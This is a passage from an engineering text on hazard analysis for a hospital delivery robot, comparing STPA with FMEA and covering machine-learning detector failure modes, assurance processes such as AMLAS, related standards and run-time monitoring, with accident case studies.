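Leveson and Thomas also object to assigning failure probabilities to software and people at all, because neither fails at random in the way these formulas assume. The objection is weaker for a detector than for ordinary code, because the detector's makers can measure how often it misses people in a large set of pictures. But the measured rate holds only for wards where people stand, walk and crouch about as often as they do in the pictures.

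### STPA, from the commands

Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, had leg sensors that signalled touchdown so that the software could shut off the descent engines. As Leveson and Thomas explain, the sensors gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals but left them out of the software requirements. The software engineers had also made the software start reading the sensors early, to spread out the processor's work. It took the false signals for a landing and cut the engines 40 m above the ground. Engineers could not have found this failure by looking for broken parts, because no part was broken.

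Leveson and Thomas designed STPA to find accidents of this kind as well as those that begin with a broken part. They treat safety as a control problem, in which accidents happen when the people and machines in charge of a process don't keep it within safe limits. The analysis has four steps.

**Losses and hazards.** The people with a stake in the system decide what they can't afford to lose. At the hospital, the main loss is the injury or death of a patient, visitor or member of staff. It includes the death of a patient whose treatment came too late, even if the robot never touched him. The engineers then list the states of the whole system that could lead to this loss:

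- H-1: the robot moves toward a person without enough room to stop.
- H-2: the robot obstructs a route that an emergency team needs.

Leveson and Thomas exclude component failures, such as "the camera fails", from the list of hazards at this stage because an engineer who begins with them can easily overlook other causes. They suggest listing no more than about seven to ten hazards. An engineer can turn each hazard into a safety constraint by reversing it ("the robot must not obstruct a route that an emergency team needs"). The engineer can also add a constraint that limits the harm if the hazard occurs anyway ("staff must be able to clear the route within a set time").

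H-2 is not obvious to someone who builds robots, but a nurse would probably think of it at once, which is a practical reason to include one in the analysis.

Next, the engineers draw the **control structure**, a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. The robot's controller commands the motors and brakes, and the detector sends it a list of people. Ward staff give the robot its destinations, and it reports its deliveries to them. Hospital managers set the procedures for staff. According to Leveson and Thomas, some flaws are obvious from the diagram alone. This diagram shows that the hospital's emergency alarm reaches the medical team but not the robot, and that staff have no command to make the robot move aside.

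**Unsafe control actions.** The engineers then take each command and look for circumstances in which it would lead to a hazard. A command can be unsafe because the controller doesn't give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time, or keeps it up for too long or too short a time. This is the result for the robot's brake command:

| How the command is unsafe | Circumstances | Hazard |
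|---|---|---|
| Not given | A person is in the path | H-1 |
| Given | The robot is across the door of the resuscitation room and an emergency team is on its way | H-2 |
| Given too late | A person is less than 0.75 m ahead | H-1 |
| Ended too soon | The person is still in the path | H-1 |
| Kept up too long | An emergency team is waiting to get through the door | H-2 |

The first row includes the crouching patient, so an engineer can find this case with either STPA or FMEA. The rows for H-2 have no counterpart in the FMEA table.

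Finally, the engineers write loss scenarios, which describe how each unsafe command could come about. Suppose a patient's heart stops in the resuscitation room, and the alarm sounds as the robot is passing. A doctor runs round the corner into the robot's path. The detector registers him, the controller applies the brakes, and the robot stops half a metre short of him, across the doorway. Two nurses then arrive with a trolley of equipment. They are also in the robot's path, so the controller keeps the brakes on for as long as the staff wait there, and they can't get in to the patient.

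No part has failed. The camera, detector, controller and brakes have all done what their makers required of them.

Leveson and Thomas look for the causes of an unsafe command partly in the controller's "process model", its internal picture of the situation. The robot's controller has a record of people but not of doors or emergencies, because nothing supplies that information. A nurse also has a picture of the situation, and she may expect the robot to get out of the way when it hears the alarm, as a porter would, and lose several seconds before she tries to push it. Engineers also have to consider correct commands that have no effect, for example when the controller signals the brakes to release but they stick.

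The engineers can use these scenarios to derive new requirements, such as a connection to the hospital's alarm and a handle that releases the brakes. A robot forbidden to brake in the doorway would run into the doctor, so they have to prevent the conflict earlier, perhaps by holding the robot back until there is room for it on the far side of the door.

A stop that works as intended can cause trouble outside hospitals too. Leveson and Thomas describe a rental company in Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. When ferries carried the cars with their engines off, the device disabled them, and the ferry service came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived to remove the cars.

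An engineer could have found the blocked door with FMEA if she had listed "keep doorways clear" among the robot's functions. But she would be more likely to list what the robot is for, such as carrying meals and stopping for people, and a correct stop is not a failure of either. Once she knows about the doorway, she can correct the FMEA table by splitting "stops needlessly" into two rows, one for the open corridor and one for the doorway, where the severity is far above 3.

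STPA is a worst-case method and doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is. Leveson and Thomas tell engineers to keep an unsafe command on the list even if the design already has a safeguard against it. Engineers can rank the results by the losses they lead to, but they need another method to determine whether a doorway will be blocked every week or once in the robot's lifetime.

Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that the control diagram also leaves out physical layout. It shows who commands the brakes but not where the doors are. This analysis included the resuscitation room only because somebody knew the ward.

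### Comparing the methods on one system

Leveson and Thomas claim that in all of the many evaluations comparing STPA with older methods, analysts using STPA found every cause that the older methods had revealed and many more, at much lower cost. Their handbook gives no data to support this and refers readers to workshop presentations. Sulaman and colleagues point out that people who introduced STPA or helped develop it made several of the earlier comparisons. In one of these, on a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over oceans, the analysts used STPA to identify 19 safety requirements missing from both official analyses.

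Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA and FMEA on a car system that uses radar and a camera to look for obstacles, warns the driver, and brakes automatically if the driver doesn't respond. Sulaman had already analysed the system with STPA in 2014 and identified 14 inadequate commands or events. To provide a separate check, Beer analysed it with FMEA, using the same documents but not looking at the STPA results. He listed more than 20 failure modes.

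These two counts don't show which method is better, because they measure different things. One inadequate command, such as braking too late, can result from many component failures. Sulaman therefore matched the hazards from the two analyses and separated those found by both from those found by only one. He also classified them by type, such as software, human and component interaction errors. Beer reviewed the matching and identified one more hazard that both analyses had found.

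The team concluded that the two methods gave similar results and estimated that both analyses took about the same time, although they didn't measure it precisely. Both findings are evidence against the claim that STPA always reveals much more for much less effort. But one car system is a small sample, so the findings don't refute the claim that STPA can reveal more.

The design also makes it hard to tell whether the differences came from the methods or the analysts. A different analyst used each method, and Beer already had experience with safety-critical systems. Swapping the analysts might have changed the lists as much as switching between FMEA and STPA did. Beer's correction shows that even deciding whether two hazards are the same takes judgement. A better experiment would randomly assign many analysts to the methods.

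But even a much larger experiment of this kind couldn't show that either method is complete. Sulaman and colleagues call a method effective if it leads to many relevant hazards and few irrelevant ones. This measures only what the analysts found, and nobody has a complete list of hazards to compare it with. Two analysts who agree on every hazard may both have missed the same ones. That was a real possibility here, because both worked from the same system description, which the team had compiled from patents and published papers. If the description left out a feature of the car or the road, neither analyst was likely to consider it.

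Past accidents offer a stricter test because investigators have already established at least one cause. Leveson and Thomas report cases in which analysts examined a system without knowing about its accident, and only those who used STPA found the cause. This is better evidence than a longer list, if the researchers didn't choose accidents that suited the method. It still doesn't show that the analysts found the causes of accidents that haven't happened yet.

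Leveson and Thomas describe STPA's list of the ways a command can be unsafe as "provably complete". That may well be true, since a controller either gives a command or doesn't, and if it gives one, the content, timing or duration can be wrong. However, the proof doesn't extend to the circumstances an engineer considers under each heading. "The controller brakes when it shouldn't" covers the blocked doorway in principle, but the engineers at the hospital will list that case only if someone tells them about the door.

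MIT (2024) lists several standards that mention STPA, including UL 2800-1, a 2022 standard for medical devices that work together. A manufacturer that has used FMEA for decades can try STPA without abandoning FMEA. It can use STPA early, while it is still cheap to add an alarm connection or change a route, and FMEA once it has chosen the camera and brakes. It can then draw fault trees for the few events that matter most. Before the robot starts work, the engineers should also walk its route with a nurse, because the ward may have other doors that nobody has told them about.

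## Failure modes of machine-learning components

An engineer using FMEA on the hospital robot can trace weak braking to worn pads. If the robot misses a person, she can trace the failure only as far as "too few training pictures of some postures", and examining the detector's internals won't tell her more. Like most detectors of its kind, it is a neural network, which turns a picture into an answer through layers of simple arithmetic. Its code is short and may be flawless, but its behaviour depends on millions of numbers adjusted during training, and no single one represents crouching people.

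She can still assess the detector by starting from the hazards. She establishes what it contributes to each hazard, the surroundings it has to work in, and what it must achieve there. Then she considers how its output could be wrong, what could cause that, and what the robot would do as a result.

### Behaviour without a specification

Programmers write braking software to a list of requirements, and a reviewer can trace each requirement to the code that meets it. A learned component gets most of its requirements from its training data. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (2022) points out in *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* that the data contain these requirements only implicitly, as pairs of inputs and desired outputs, so nobody can review them directly. To find a gap in the requirements, a reviewer might have to notice that hardly any of 50,000 pictures of people in corridors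 show someone crouching.

The makers of a hospital robot can't write a complete specification for its machine-learning components. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) surveys the published methods and finds that nobody can fully specify even the concept "pedestrian". The robot's makers would have to decide how to classify a child in a pushchair, a patient under a blanket on a trolley, and a nurse's reflection in a glass door. The paper favours partial specifications, such as describing a person as a jointed wire frame, which captures some of what all people have in common. How much of a specification is enough remains an open question.

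ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report better known as ISO/IEC TR 5469, lists the missing specification among the main obstacles to verification. Another obstacle is that engineers can't isolate a single behaviour. In the robot's detector, the same parameters help to find both standing and crouching people. If the makers retrain it on more crouching people, it may get slightly worse at finding someone on crutches, so they have to repeat all their tests, not just the one that failed.

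Some systems don't need machine learning. Farrell and colleagues describe an assistant for emergency departments that suggests diagnoses by applying rules from clinicians, partly so that staff can examine how it reached each suggestion. But hand-written rules have never found people in pictures nearly as well as trained models do, so rules aren't really an option for the robot's makers.

### From a hazard to a requirement

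The STPA of the robot identified two hazards: moving toward a person without enough room to stop, and obstructing an emergency route. The detector can contribute to both. It may miss a person in the corridor, or report a person who isn't there while the robot is crossing the door of the resuscitation room. The detector's makers therefore need a limit on each kind of error and can't just raise its sensitivity.

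Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, derive such limits for a detector that finds stop signs for an automated car. They begin with the number of missed signs that would be acceptable, which engineers might set by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. Suppose the answer is one sign in 100,000 miles. If the car passes 200 stop signs every 1,000 miles, it passes 20,000 in that distance, so it may miss one sign in 20,000. The engineers then work out how many frames the car's decision software needs in order to register a sign, and how far away the sign must be for the car to stop comfortably on a bad road. Paterson and colleagues arrive at three requirements:

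- The detector finds any stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 m.
- In each frame, the probability that it reports a stop sign where there is none is below 1%.
- It places each sign within 1.2 m of its true position.

The 95% figure could apply to each sign separately or to the pooled frames from all signs. At 30 mph, a car covers 80 m in about six seconds, or 180 frames at a typical video rate of 30 a second. If the figure applies to each sign, the detector can miss up to nine of these frames, during which the car travels about 4 m. If it applies to the pooled frames, a detector could pass while missing one sign in twenty completely.

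Engineers then have to convert these requirements into something developers can measure. Paterson and colleagues choose a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines missed signs, false detections and misplaced boxes over a whole set of test pictures. A single score is convenient, but a detector could miss more signs, make fewer false detections and keep the same score. Paterson and colleagues accept that the engineers must show separately that a detector with this score meets all three requirements.

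These figures hold only within the operational design domain. "The hospital's corridors" is too vague a description of that domain to test against. Paterson and colleagues describe the stop-sign detector's surroundings with six features: rain, fog, the angle of glare, the general light level, how much of the sign is hidden, and how badly it is damaged. Each has three or four levels, which makes 1,728 combinations, although a few of these can't occur. For the robot, the features would include the light, the floor, and people's postures, clothing and wheelchairs.

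A feature missing from this list is likely to be missing from the requirements, the training data and the tests too. If nobody lists posture, nobody writes a requirement about it, and the developers probably won't collect pictures of crouching people for training or testing. The detector then passes its tests because they have the same gap as the training data. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that researchers are still working on how to show that such a description is complete.

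### How the output can be wrong

The basic robot's detector marks only people. Suppose a later version also labels wheelchairs and trolleys and gives each answer a confidence score. Its output can be wrong in six ways:

| Error | Example | Effect on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | No entry for a patient on the floor | Drives on |
| Invented | A reflection marked as a person | Stops needlessly, perhaps in a doorway |
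| Misclassified | An occupied wheelchair marked as empty | Passes too close |
| Misplaced | A person in the path marked beside it | Drives on |
| Late | A list that is three seconds old | Brakes too late |
| Overconfident | A score of 0.99 for "clear" in a picture full of glare | Doesn't slow down as it would if in doubt |

Locating an object in the wrong place can be dangerous even when the detector labels it correctly. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a car on a motorway that passes a sign meant only for vehicles leaving at the next junction. If the detector wrongly locates the sign on the main carriageway, the car may stop abruptly in fast traffic.

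Lateness is often easier to control in a neural network than in other software. The Safety-Critical Systems Club explains that many networks carry out the same calculation for every input, so engineers can measure how long it takes. A route planner, by contrast, may need much longer for a difficult route than for an easy one.

A network can give a high confidence score to a wrong answer, so developers need to compare scores with results. Of 1,000 answers with a score of 0.9, about 900 should be correct. If only 700 are, the controller shouldn't treat 0.9 as near certainty.

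The harm from an error also depends on what the error leads the system to do. Suppose two detectors each misread 20 of 1,000 give-way signs. Detector A reads all 20 as stop signs, so the car halts when it only had to yield. That annoys the driver behind and might occasionally cause a rear-end collision. Detector B reads them as 30 mph signs, so the car may enter the junction at 30 mph without checking for a gap in traffic. Both detectors are 98% accurate on these signs, but detector B is far more dangerous.

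Shahbeigi and Hawkins note that missing a speed limit sign is less risky on an empty road than on a busy one. Engineers therefore can't assign a severity to an error without describing the situation.

### What causes the errors

**Gaps in the data** caused the collision with the crouching patient. Any collection of ordinary pictures includes few rare situations, and ISO/IEC warn that adding more data can make this worse. If the makers add a million pictures from the wards and nearly all show people walking, training will give even less weight to the few that show someone crouching.

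A network can also learn a shortcut, a pattern that works in the training data but not in use. If every training picture of a patient in a gown also shows a bed, the network may depend on the bed. Testing with pictures from the same ward won't reveal this, because the beds are there too. The Safety-Critical Systems Club recommends measuring at least part of the performance on an entirely independent dataset, which costs more.

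**Changed conditions** can make a good detector perform worse even if nobody alters it. The hospital may buy gowns in a new colour, or the winter sun may shine down a corridor that was shaded when the makers took their pictures. The change can also be inside the robot. Developers often train a network on a powerful computer, then store its numbers less precisely so that it fits on a small one. Paterson and colleagues advise engineers to repeat the tests on the small computer because this rounding can reduce performance.

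**Wrong or inconsistent labels** are a less obvious cause. People usually label the training pictures by hand, and the same person doesn't always label the same picture the same way. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and were 81% consistent on average. The figure probably doesn't apply to pictures of people, since a standing adult is easier to label than the topic of a web page. But labellers are likely to hesitate over the cases that matter here, such as a patient half hidden by a curtain.

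In a **deliberate attack**, someone can add a few specially made pictures to the training data so that the network later fails whenever a certain pattern appears. They can also change an input so slightly that a person would hardly notice, yet the network gives a different answer with high confidence. Even the makers of a hospital robot, which isn't an obvious target, may well have started from a network that someone else trained, and that network could contain a hidden trigger. The Safety-Critical Systems Club warns that ordinary tests are unlikely to find one. Knowing where the network came from is better protection than those tests.

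These causes need different remedies. Adding more pictures fills a gap in the training data, but it doesn't help if the labels are wrong, and the new pictures do harm if an attacker supplied them.

Although FMEA can't divide the network into meaningful parts, engineers can apply it to the steps of training: collecting pictures, labelling them, adjusting the network and copying it to the robot. Engineers can list ways each step can go wrong. ISO/IEC include a version of FMEA for training, and Torc, which develops self-driving trucks, presents another in *Introducing The ML FMEA*. Khlaaf's objection that an analysis of parts can miss behaviour of the whole system still applies.

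### The collision in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an experimental automated car operated by Uber hit and killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) summarises the investigators' analysis of how the system behaved up to the impact.

The car's sensors had detected her, and the system had treated her as an obstacle, but its classification of her kept changing and resetting during the last five seconds. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in automatic braking and relied on its own, which did not brake until a fraction of a second before the collision. A car at 40 mph covers about 90 m in five seconds, which is normally more than enough room to stop.

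This failure doesn't fit neatly into one row of the table. The system detected her, and some of its changing labels may have been right. The danger came from the sequence of labels and from how the rest of the car used them. The detector could have scored reasonably well on a test that graded each frame separately.

The Safety-Critical Systems Club's example of an uncertain label is a person walking next to a bicycle, whom some labellers will call a "pedestrian" and others a "cyclist". Inconsistent labels could cause this kind of instability, but Ladkin's summary doesn't establish why the classification changed.

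Shahbeigi and Hawkins count the crash among accidents caused by poor requirements, which seems a more useful diagnosis. If the car had been required to brake for any solid object in its path, whatever the label, the changing labels would have mattered much less. But a car that brakes for every drifting plastic bag may cause collisions behind it. Somebody has to resolve that conflict at the level of the whole car, because making the detector more accurate will not resolve it.

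### Why test accuracy is not a hazard rate

Suppose the hospital robot's detector misses people in 0.1% of test frames. A visitor steps out of a doorway 2.25 m ahead of the robot and stands still. The robot needs 0.75 m to stop, so it can travel 1.5 m, which takes one second, before it must brake. The detector processes ten frames in that second and must detect the visitor in at least one.

Misses in consecutive frames are not independent, because the frames are nearly the same picture. One patch of glare on the lens can last for the whole second and cause misses in all ten frames. If the misses were independent, the probability of ten in a row would be 0.001¹⁰, or 10⁻³⁰, and with 200 such encounters a day the robot would fail to stop about once in 10²⁵ years.

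The difference depends on how likely the detector is to miss someone again after it has just missed him. If p is the probability of a miss in any one frame, and q is the probability of a miss given that the previous frame was also a miss, then the probability P of ten misses in a row is:

P = p × q⁹

If frames are independent, q equals p and P is 10⁻³⁰. If q is 0.9, P is about 0.0004, and the robot fails to stop about every 13 days. If every miss lasts for the whole encounter, q is 1 and P is 0.001, or one failure every five days. The detector misses 0.1% of frames in all three cases, so the test result is the same for a robot that practically never fails and one that fails every five days. To estimate q, testers need continuous video of whole encounters, because separate pictures contain no information about it.

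Encounters may not be independent of each other. If the robot carries lunch down the same sunny corridor at noon every day, its failures will cluster there. A monthly average would not show that patients in that corridor are exposed to more of the failures.

False alarms can persist in the same way. Under the 1% limit for false stop-sign detections, a car that processes 30 frames a second could report a nonexistent sign about every three seconds. Its software can filter out random errors by requiring a detection in several frames, but this does not help with a round red advertisement that looks like a stop sign in every frame.

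The mix of test pictures is another reason not to read an error rate as a hazard rate. Developers often add rare cases on purpose, which can make the error rate higher than it would be on the ward, while a collection of easy pictures makes it lower. Shahbeigi and Hawkins conclude that a detector's recall, the share of real people it finds, does not translate directly into safe or unsafe operation, whether it is high or low. To get from a miss rate to a collision rate, the hospital also needs to know how often people are in the robot's path and how often they fail to step aside.

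### AMLAS

AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is a process developed at the University of York for collecting evidence about a learned component and arranging it into a safety case. Paterson and colleagues, who include some of its developers, divide it into six stages and use the stop-sign detector as their example:

| Stage | What the engineers do | Stop-sign example |
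|---|---|---|
| Scope | Identify the component's role, surroundings and safety requirements | Find any sign within 80 m |
| Requirements | Turn these into measurable limits | Mean average precision of at least 0.90 in rain, fog and glare |
| Data | Specify, collect and check the pictures | Add artificial pictures because too few show heavy rain |
| Training | Choose a network and record the reasons | Balance missed signs against invented ones |
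| Verification | Test with pictures the developers haven't used | Increase the fog until the detector fails |
| Deployment | Test in the real system and watch for changes | Repeat the tests on the car's own computer |

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg et al., 2022) presents a safety case for a learned pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system, and reports that a full application of the method produces 34 pieces of evidence. The stages don't have a strict order. If the detector fails in fog, for example, the engineers may have to return to data collection and gather more foggy images.

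In the data stage, engineers check that the pictures are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, but they can disagree about what these criteria require. In the worked example, the pictures come from Germany, and the engineers remove those with signs that don't occur on British roads. The Safety-Critical Systems Club suggests that training on signs from around the world may make a detector of British signs more robust. Both approaches can be right if the foreign signs are used only for training and not in the final test.

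The verification stage comes closest to a search for failure modes. A separate team collects realistic but difficult pictures, such as a half-hidden sign in fog at dusk. The engineers can also add artificial fog in small steps to find the point where the detector stops meeting its requirement, then compare that with the fog they expect on the road. Paterson and colleagues plot the detector's performance against fog, with the limit halfway along the fog scale, but they present the curve as an illustration, not a measurement of a real detector.

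Teams have also applied AMLAS to real systems. One team worked on software that recommends doses of fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and found it hard to define an unsafe recommendation. Another built a complete safety argument for a wildfire alert around two hazards, missed fires and false alarms.

A system that helps diagnose prostate cancer may be the most instructive case. After doctors began using it, they found a hazard missing from the original analysis, which the team then had to revisit. The system could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the diseased tissue on the map it gave the doctors. Such a result would have passed a test that only counted correct diagnoses.

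These applications show that engineers can carry out the process and that it sometimes reveals problems, but not that components assessed with AMLAS cause less harm than others. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating the process, and they list basic questions as open, including how to choose precise measures for safety requirements and how to justify the data on safety grounds. AMLAS mainly covers components that learn from labelled examples and then stay fixed, which excludes large language models.

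Shahbeigi and Hawkins are more critical, although Hawkins helped to develop AMLAS. They find that it specifies what engineers need to demonstrate but doesn't give detailed methods for writing the requirements or judging whether they are sufficient. Their survey also found few practical ways to trace a requirement through the data to a network's behaviour, especially after repeated retraining. The robot's makers could complete all six stages and still have no agreed way to decide how many pictures of crouching people are enough.

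### ISO 21448 and ISO/IEC TR 5469

ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise without a fault, either because a system's performance is limited or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions. Under ISO 21448, engineers only need to recognise that the detector can't reliably find crouching people and that this could injure someone, without having to settle whether the gap in the training images is a fault.

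Engineers who follow ISO 21448 sort situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They change the design to address the known hazardous situations and use tests and road experience to find the unknown ones, but they can't count those they haven't found. Borg and colleagues combined ISO 21448 with AMLAS for their pedestrian detector, which makes sense because ISO 21448 covers the whole vehicle and AMLAS covers the learned part.

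ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers the use of AI in safety functions, which bring cars and other machines to a safe state or keep them there. ISO/IEC note that some established safety standards forbid AI in this role. The report classifies AI by how much depends on it. At level A1, AI is part of a safety-related system and can make decisions automatically. At level C, it isn't part of a safety function but can affect one indirectly. At level D, it has no effect on safety functions because the designers have separated it from them sufficiently.

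The hospital robot's detector is at level A1 because nothing else stops the robot for people. Suppose the makers add a simple laser scanner that applies the brakes whenever anything solid is close ahead. If the scanner alone keeps the risk acceptable, the detector could move to level C without being improved, because less would depend on it. At that level, its job is to make the robot slow down early so that the scanner seldom has to act.

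Ladkin criticises the report's picture of an AI system, in which a model holds knowledge and an algorithm consults it, for example to make a prediction. He contrasts this with an experimental NASA fighter aircraft from the early 2000s, whose neural network adjusted the commands to the control surfaces so that a pilot could still fly after damage. The network kept learning during the flight. Ladkin argues that it produced commands rather than predictions, and that it didn't consult a model in the way the report describes. If he is right, the report's advice doesn't necessarily apply to such a controller.

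The objection partly depends on what "model" means. Ladkin takes it to be the system's representation of the aircraft and its surroundings. If it means the trained network itself, the aircraft fits better, because ordinary software runs the network and the result is a command. Ladkin also concedes that prediction is only one of the outputs the report allows. The continued learning is harder to accommodate, and ISO/IEC themselves warn that a system that keeps changing moves away from the behaviour engineers tested. These problems have little effect on the hospital robot, because its detector stays fixed between updates and turns an image into a list.

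As Ladkin points out, the report contains only guidance, so a manufacturer can't claim to meet its requirements, although a court might still consult it as a description of good practice. Car makers have a newer, more specific document on AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) shows how to apply it to a learned object detector. For safety-critical systems in general, the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that guidance has progressed but engineers still need new standards, regulations and test methods.

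## Detecting failures while the system runs

The makers of the hospital robot can follow all this guidance and still deliver a detector that sometimes misses a person. They can reduce the danger with a run-time monitor, a separate function that checks the system while it operates and signals when something crosses a limit, as the basic robot's check for missing camera frames does.

A monitor compares a record of what the system has done so far with a stated property and gives a verdict. *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal* (Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes final verdicts from provisional ones. For the property "the detector's list is never more than 0.3 seconds old", a single older list is enough for a final verdict of "violated". Until that happens, the verdict is only "satisfied so far", because the next list may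 be late. For the property "the robot has tested its brakes since it was switched on", the verdict is "not satisfied yet" until one brake test changes it to a final "satisfied".

### Limits and spare sensors

The simplest monitors compare one number with a limit. The robot's FMEA listed no control for a detector that marks people late, but a limit check would provide one. The controller would compare the time stamp on each list from the detector with its own clock and brake if the list was too old. Similar checks catch an overheating processor or a speed above 1.5 m/s. These checks miss any wrong value within the limits, so a wrongly empty list that arrives on time passes all of them.

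Limits can also describe the operational design domain. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built a monitor that checks such limits for a network that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. It compares the aircraft's position and tilt with the limits of a set approach path, such as a maximum roll of 10°. The domain also requires clear daylight, but the monitor couldn't check that because the pictures came without weather data. The robot's makers could fit a light sensor to check for glare, but posture would be harder to check because a sensor can't detect that a patient is crouching unless something has already found the patient.

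Tighter limits catch more failures but cause more false alarms. In *RAPT* (2026), a study of monitors for humanoid robots, adding range checks to a learned monitor slightly lowered its score because the cautious limits caused extra false alarms.

Engineers usually add a second sensor to catch wrong values that lie within the limits. If two speed sensors disagree, at least one is wrong, but the monitor can't identify which. With three, it can use the value that two of them agree on. Comparing sensors catches a single sensor that drifts or sticks at a plausible value, but not a failure that affects several sensors in the same way.

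An Airbus A320 crashed near Perpignan, France, in November 2008 after a failure of that kind. The aircraft had three sensors for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, investigators found that the sensors weren't properly shielded when workers rinsed dust off the aircraft. Water got into at least two of them and froze in flight. Sensors 1 and 2 stuck at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, according to the official report as quoted by the aviation website Code7700. These readings were close to each other and normal for cruising. The crew, who had little training for test flights, didn't notice. They lost control during a low-speed check at a fairly low altitude, and all seven people on board died.

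Both frozen angle-of-attack sensors would have passed a range check, and comparing their readings would have shown a difference of only 0.4 degrees. In a simple majority vote, they would have outvoted the third sensor even if it was working. A check on how the readings change might have done better, since the angle of attack should rise as an aircraft slows down in level flight.

### Monitors written from requirements

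Engineers can also derive monitors from a system's written requirements. Farrell, Mavrakis and their team did this for the robotic arm that catches space debris. The arm, mounted on a service spacecraft, is designed to grip the nozzle of a spent rocket motor and pull the motor closer. The team wrote the arm's 20 requirements in FRET, a NASA tool that accepts a restricted form of English and translates each sentence into temporal logic, a notation for what must be true and when. They then generated monitors that read the messages between the arm's software components. For example, the requirement to capture the target at the chosen grasping point became a rule that the gripper must be near that point whenever it closes. *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (2020) describes a similar chain of tools for autonomous aircraft.

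Only eight of the 20 requirements had a monitor. The team proved some of the others mathematically on a model of the software. In the experiment, they met two more by placing the camera at the required distance and starting with the target motionless. A spacecraft in orbit would need some way to check that the debris was motionless.

The monitors read log files after each run, so they couldn't have stopped the arm. Farrell and colleagues consider it simple to run the monitors live, and they are probably right about the monitors themselves. But the arm would also need a way to respond to an alarm, which the team left for later work.

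To test the monitors, the team introduced one fault by reducing the grip force from the required 180 N to 40 N, and the target slipped out of the fingers during the pull. The monitors for grip force and pulling distance both reported violations. This was a fairly easy test, because one of the monitors directly checked the quantity the team had changed. In the log, the low force appears right before the loss of the target, so even a live alarm might have come too late to save the grip.

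The team learned more from the monitors when nobody had introduced a fault. The arm met its requirements in simulation, but on the physical test rig it pulled the target less far than required and sometimes gripped it with less than 180 N. The arm's safety mode limited the pull, and the gripper could exert at most 180 N, which it didn't always reach. The software caused neither problem. The team changed the requirements, lowering the minimum pull distance by a third and accepting any grip from 100 to 180 N, a range they had determined through experiments.

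After that change, a grip of 110 N no longer causes an alarm. That is fine if 110 N holds the target, but the monitor can't check whether the new limit is right. Monitors of this kind catch violations of the written requirements, including events in the wrong order, which a simple limit check would miss. They don't catch failures that the requirements leave out or allow by mistake.

"The robot must stop for every person in its path" is a good requirement, but a monitor can check it only with information about who is in the path. The robot lacks that information when its detector misses someone.

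### Uncertainty and unfamiliar input

A monitor that checks for people the detector has missed must assess whether the detector's output is reliable without having the correct answer. One way is to estimate how uncertain the output is. The detector's own confidence score takes the least computation, but *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, warns against using raw scores to detect failures, because a network can be wrong with high confidence. Another option, which takes more computation, is to train several networks separately and treat disagreement between them as a warning.

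Disagreement between the networks can reveal a blurred or half-hidden person but not an error that they all make, and networks trained on the same pictures would probably all overlook the crouching patient. Another weakness of confidence scores is that each one belongs to an object on the detector's list, and a missed person isn't on the list. The makers could also check scores just below the threshold for reporting a person, but they would then get alarms for coat stands.

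Another approach, called out-of-distribution detection, is to look for input unlike the training data. In a simple version, Dario and colleagues measured four properties of every training picture, including its brightness and amount of edge detail. Their monitor rejects a new picture if any of the four is more extreme than in nearly all the training pictures. More elaborate versions compare the content of the picture, or the network's internal activity, with what was normal in training.

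This kind of monitor can catch fog, glare and a noisy camera, but it misses errors on pictures that look ordinary. The crouching patient is a small pale shape in a corridor that the robot passes every day, so the brightness and edges of the whole picture would hardly change. The monitor may also raise a false alarm when the detector copes well with a strange picture, for instance after the hospital repaints its walls. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) raised this objection with experiments in which the monitor that was best at recognising unfamiliar pictures was not always the best at catching errors.

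### How many alarms are real

Suppose the makers improve the detector so that it misses only 100 people in a million encounters. They then add a monitor that catches 95% of these misses and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other encounters.

- Misses caught: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- False alarms: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999
- Share of alarms that are real: 95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%

Under 1% of the alarms are real, even though the monitor is correct in 99% of encounters. Misses are so rare that false alarms from the other encounters far outnumber them. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 encounters to about one in 10,500.

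Whether this matters depends on what an alarm does. If it stops the robot, then with 200 encounters a day the robot would stop needlessly about twice a day, and roughly every 53 days it would stop for someone the detector had missed. The needless stops seem worthwhile in a wide corridor. If the alarm went to a nurse's phone instead, she would get about 105 false alarms for each real one and would soon stop checking them. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns of the same effect on operators of such systems.

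Engineers can also create a new danger by the way they respond to false alarms. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes a feature called action suppression in the Uber test car that hit a woman in Tempe. The feature delayed planned braking for one second while the car alerted the safety driver, to avoid violent manoeuvres after false alarms. The driver began to brake only after the car had hit the woman.

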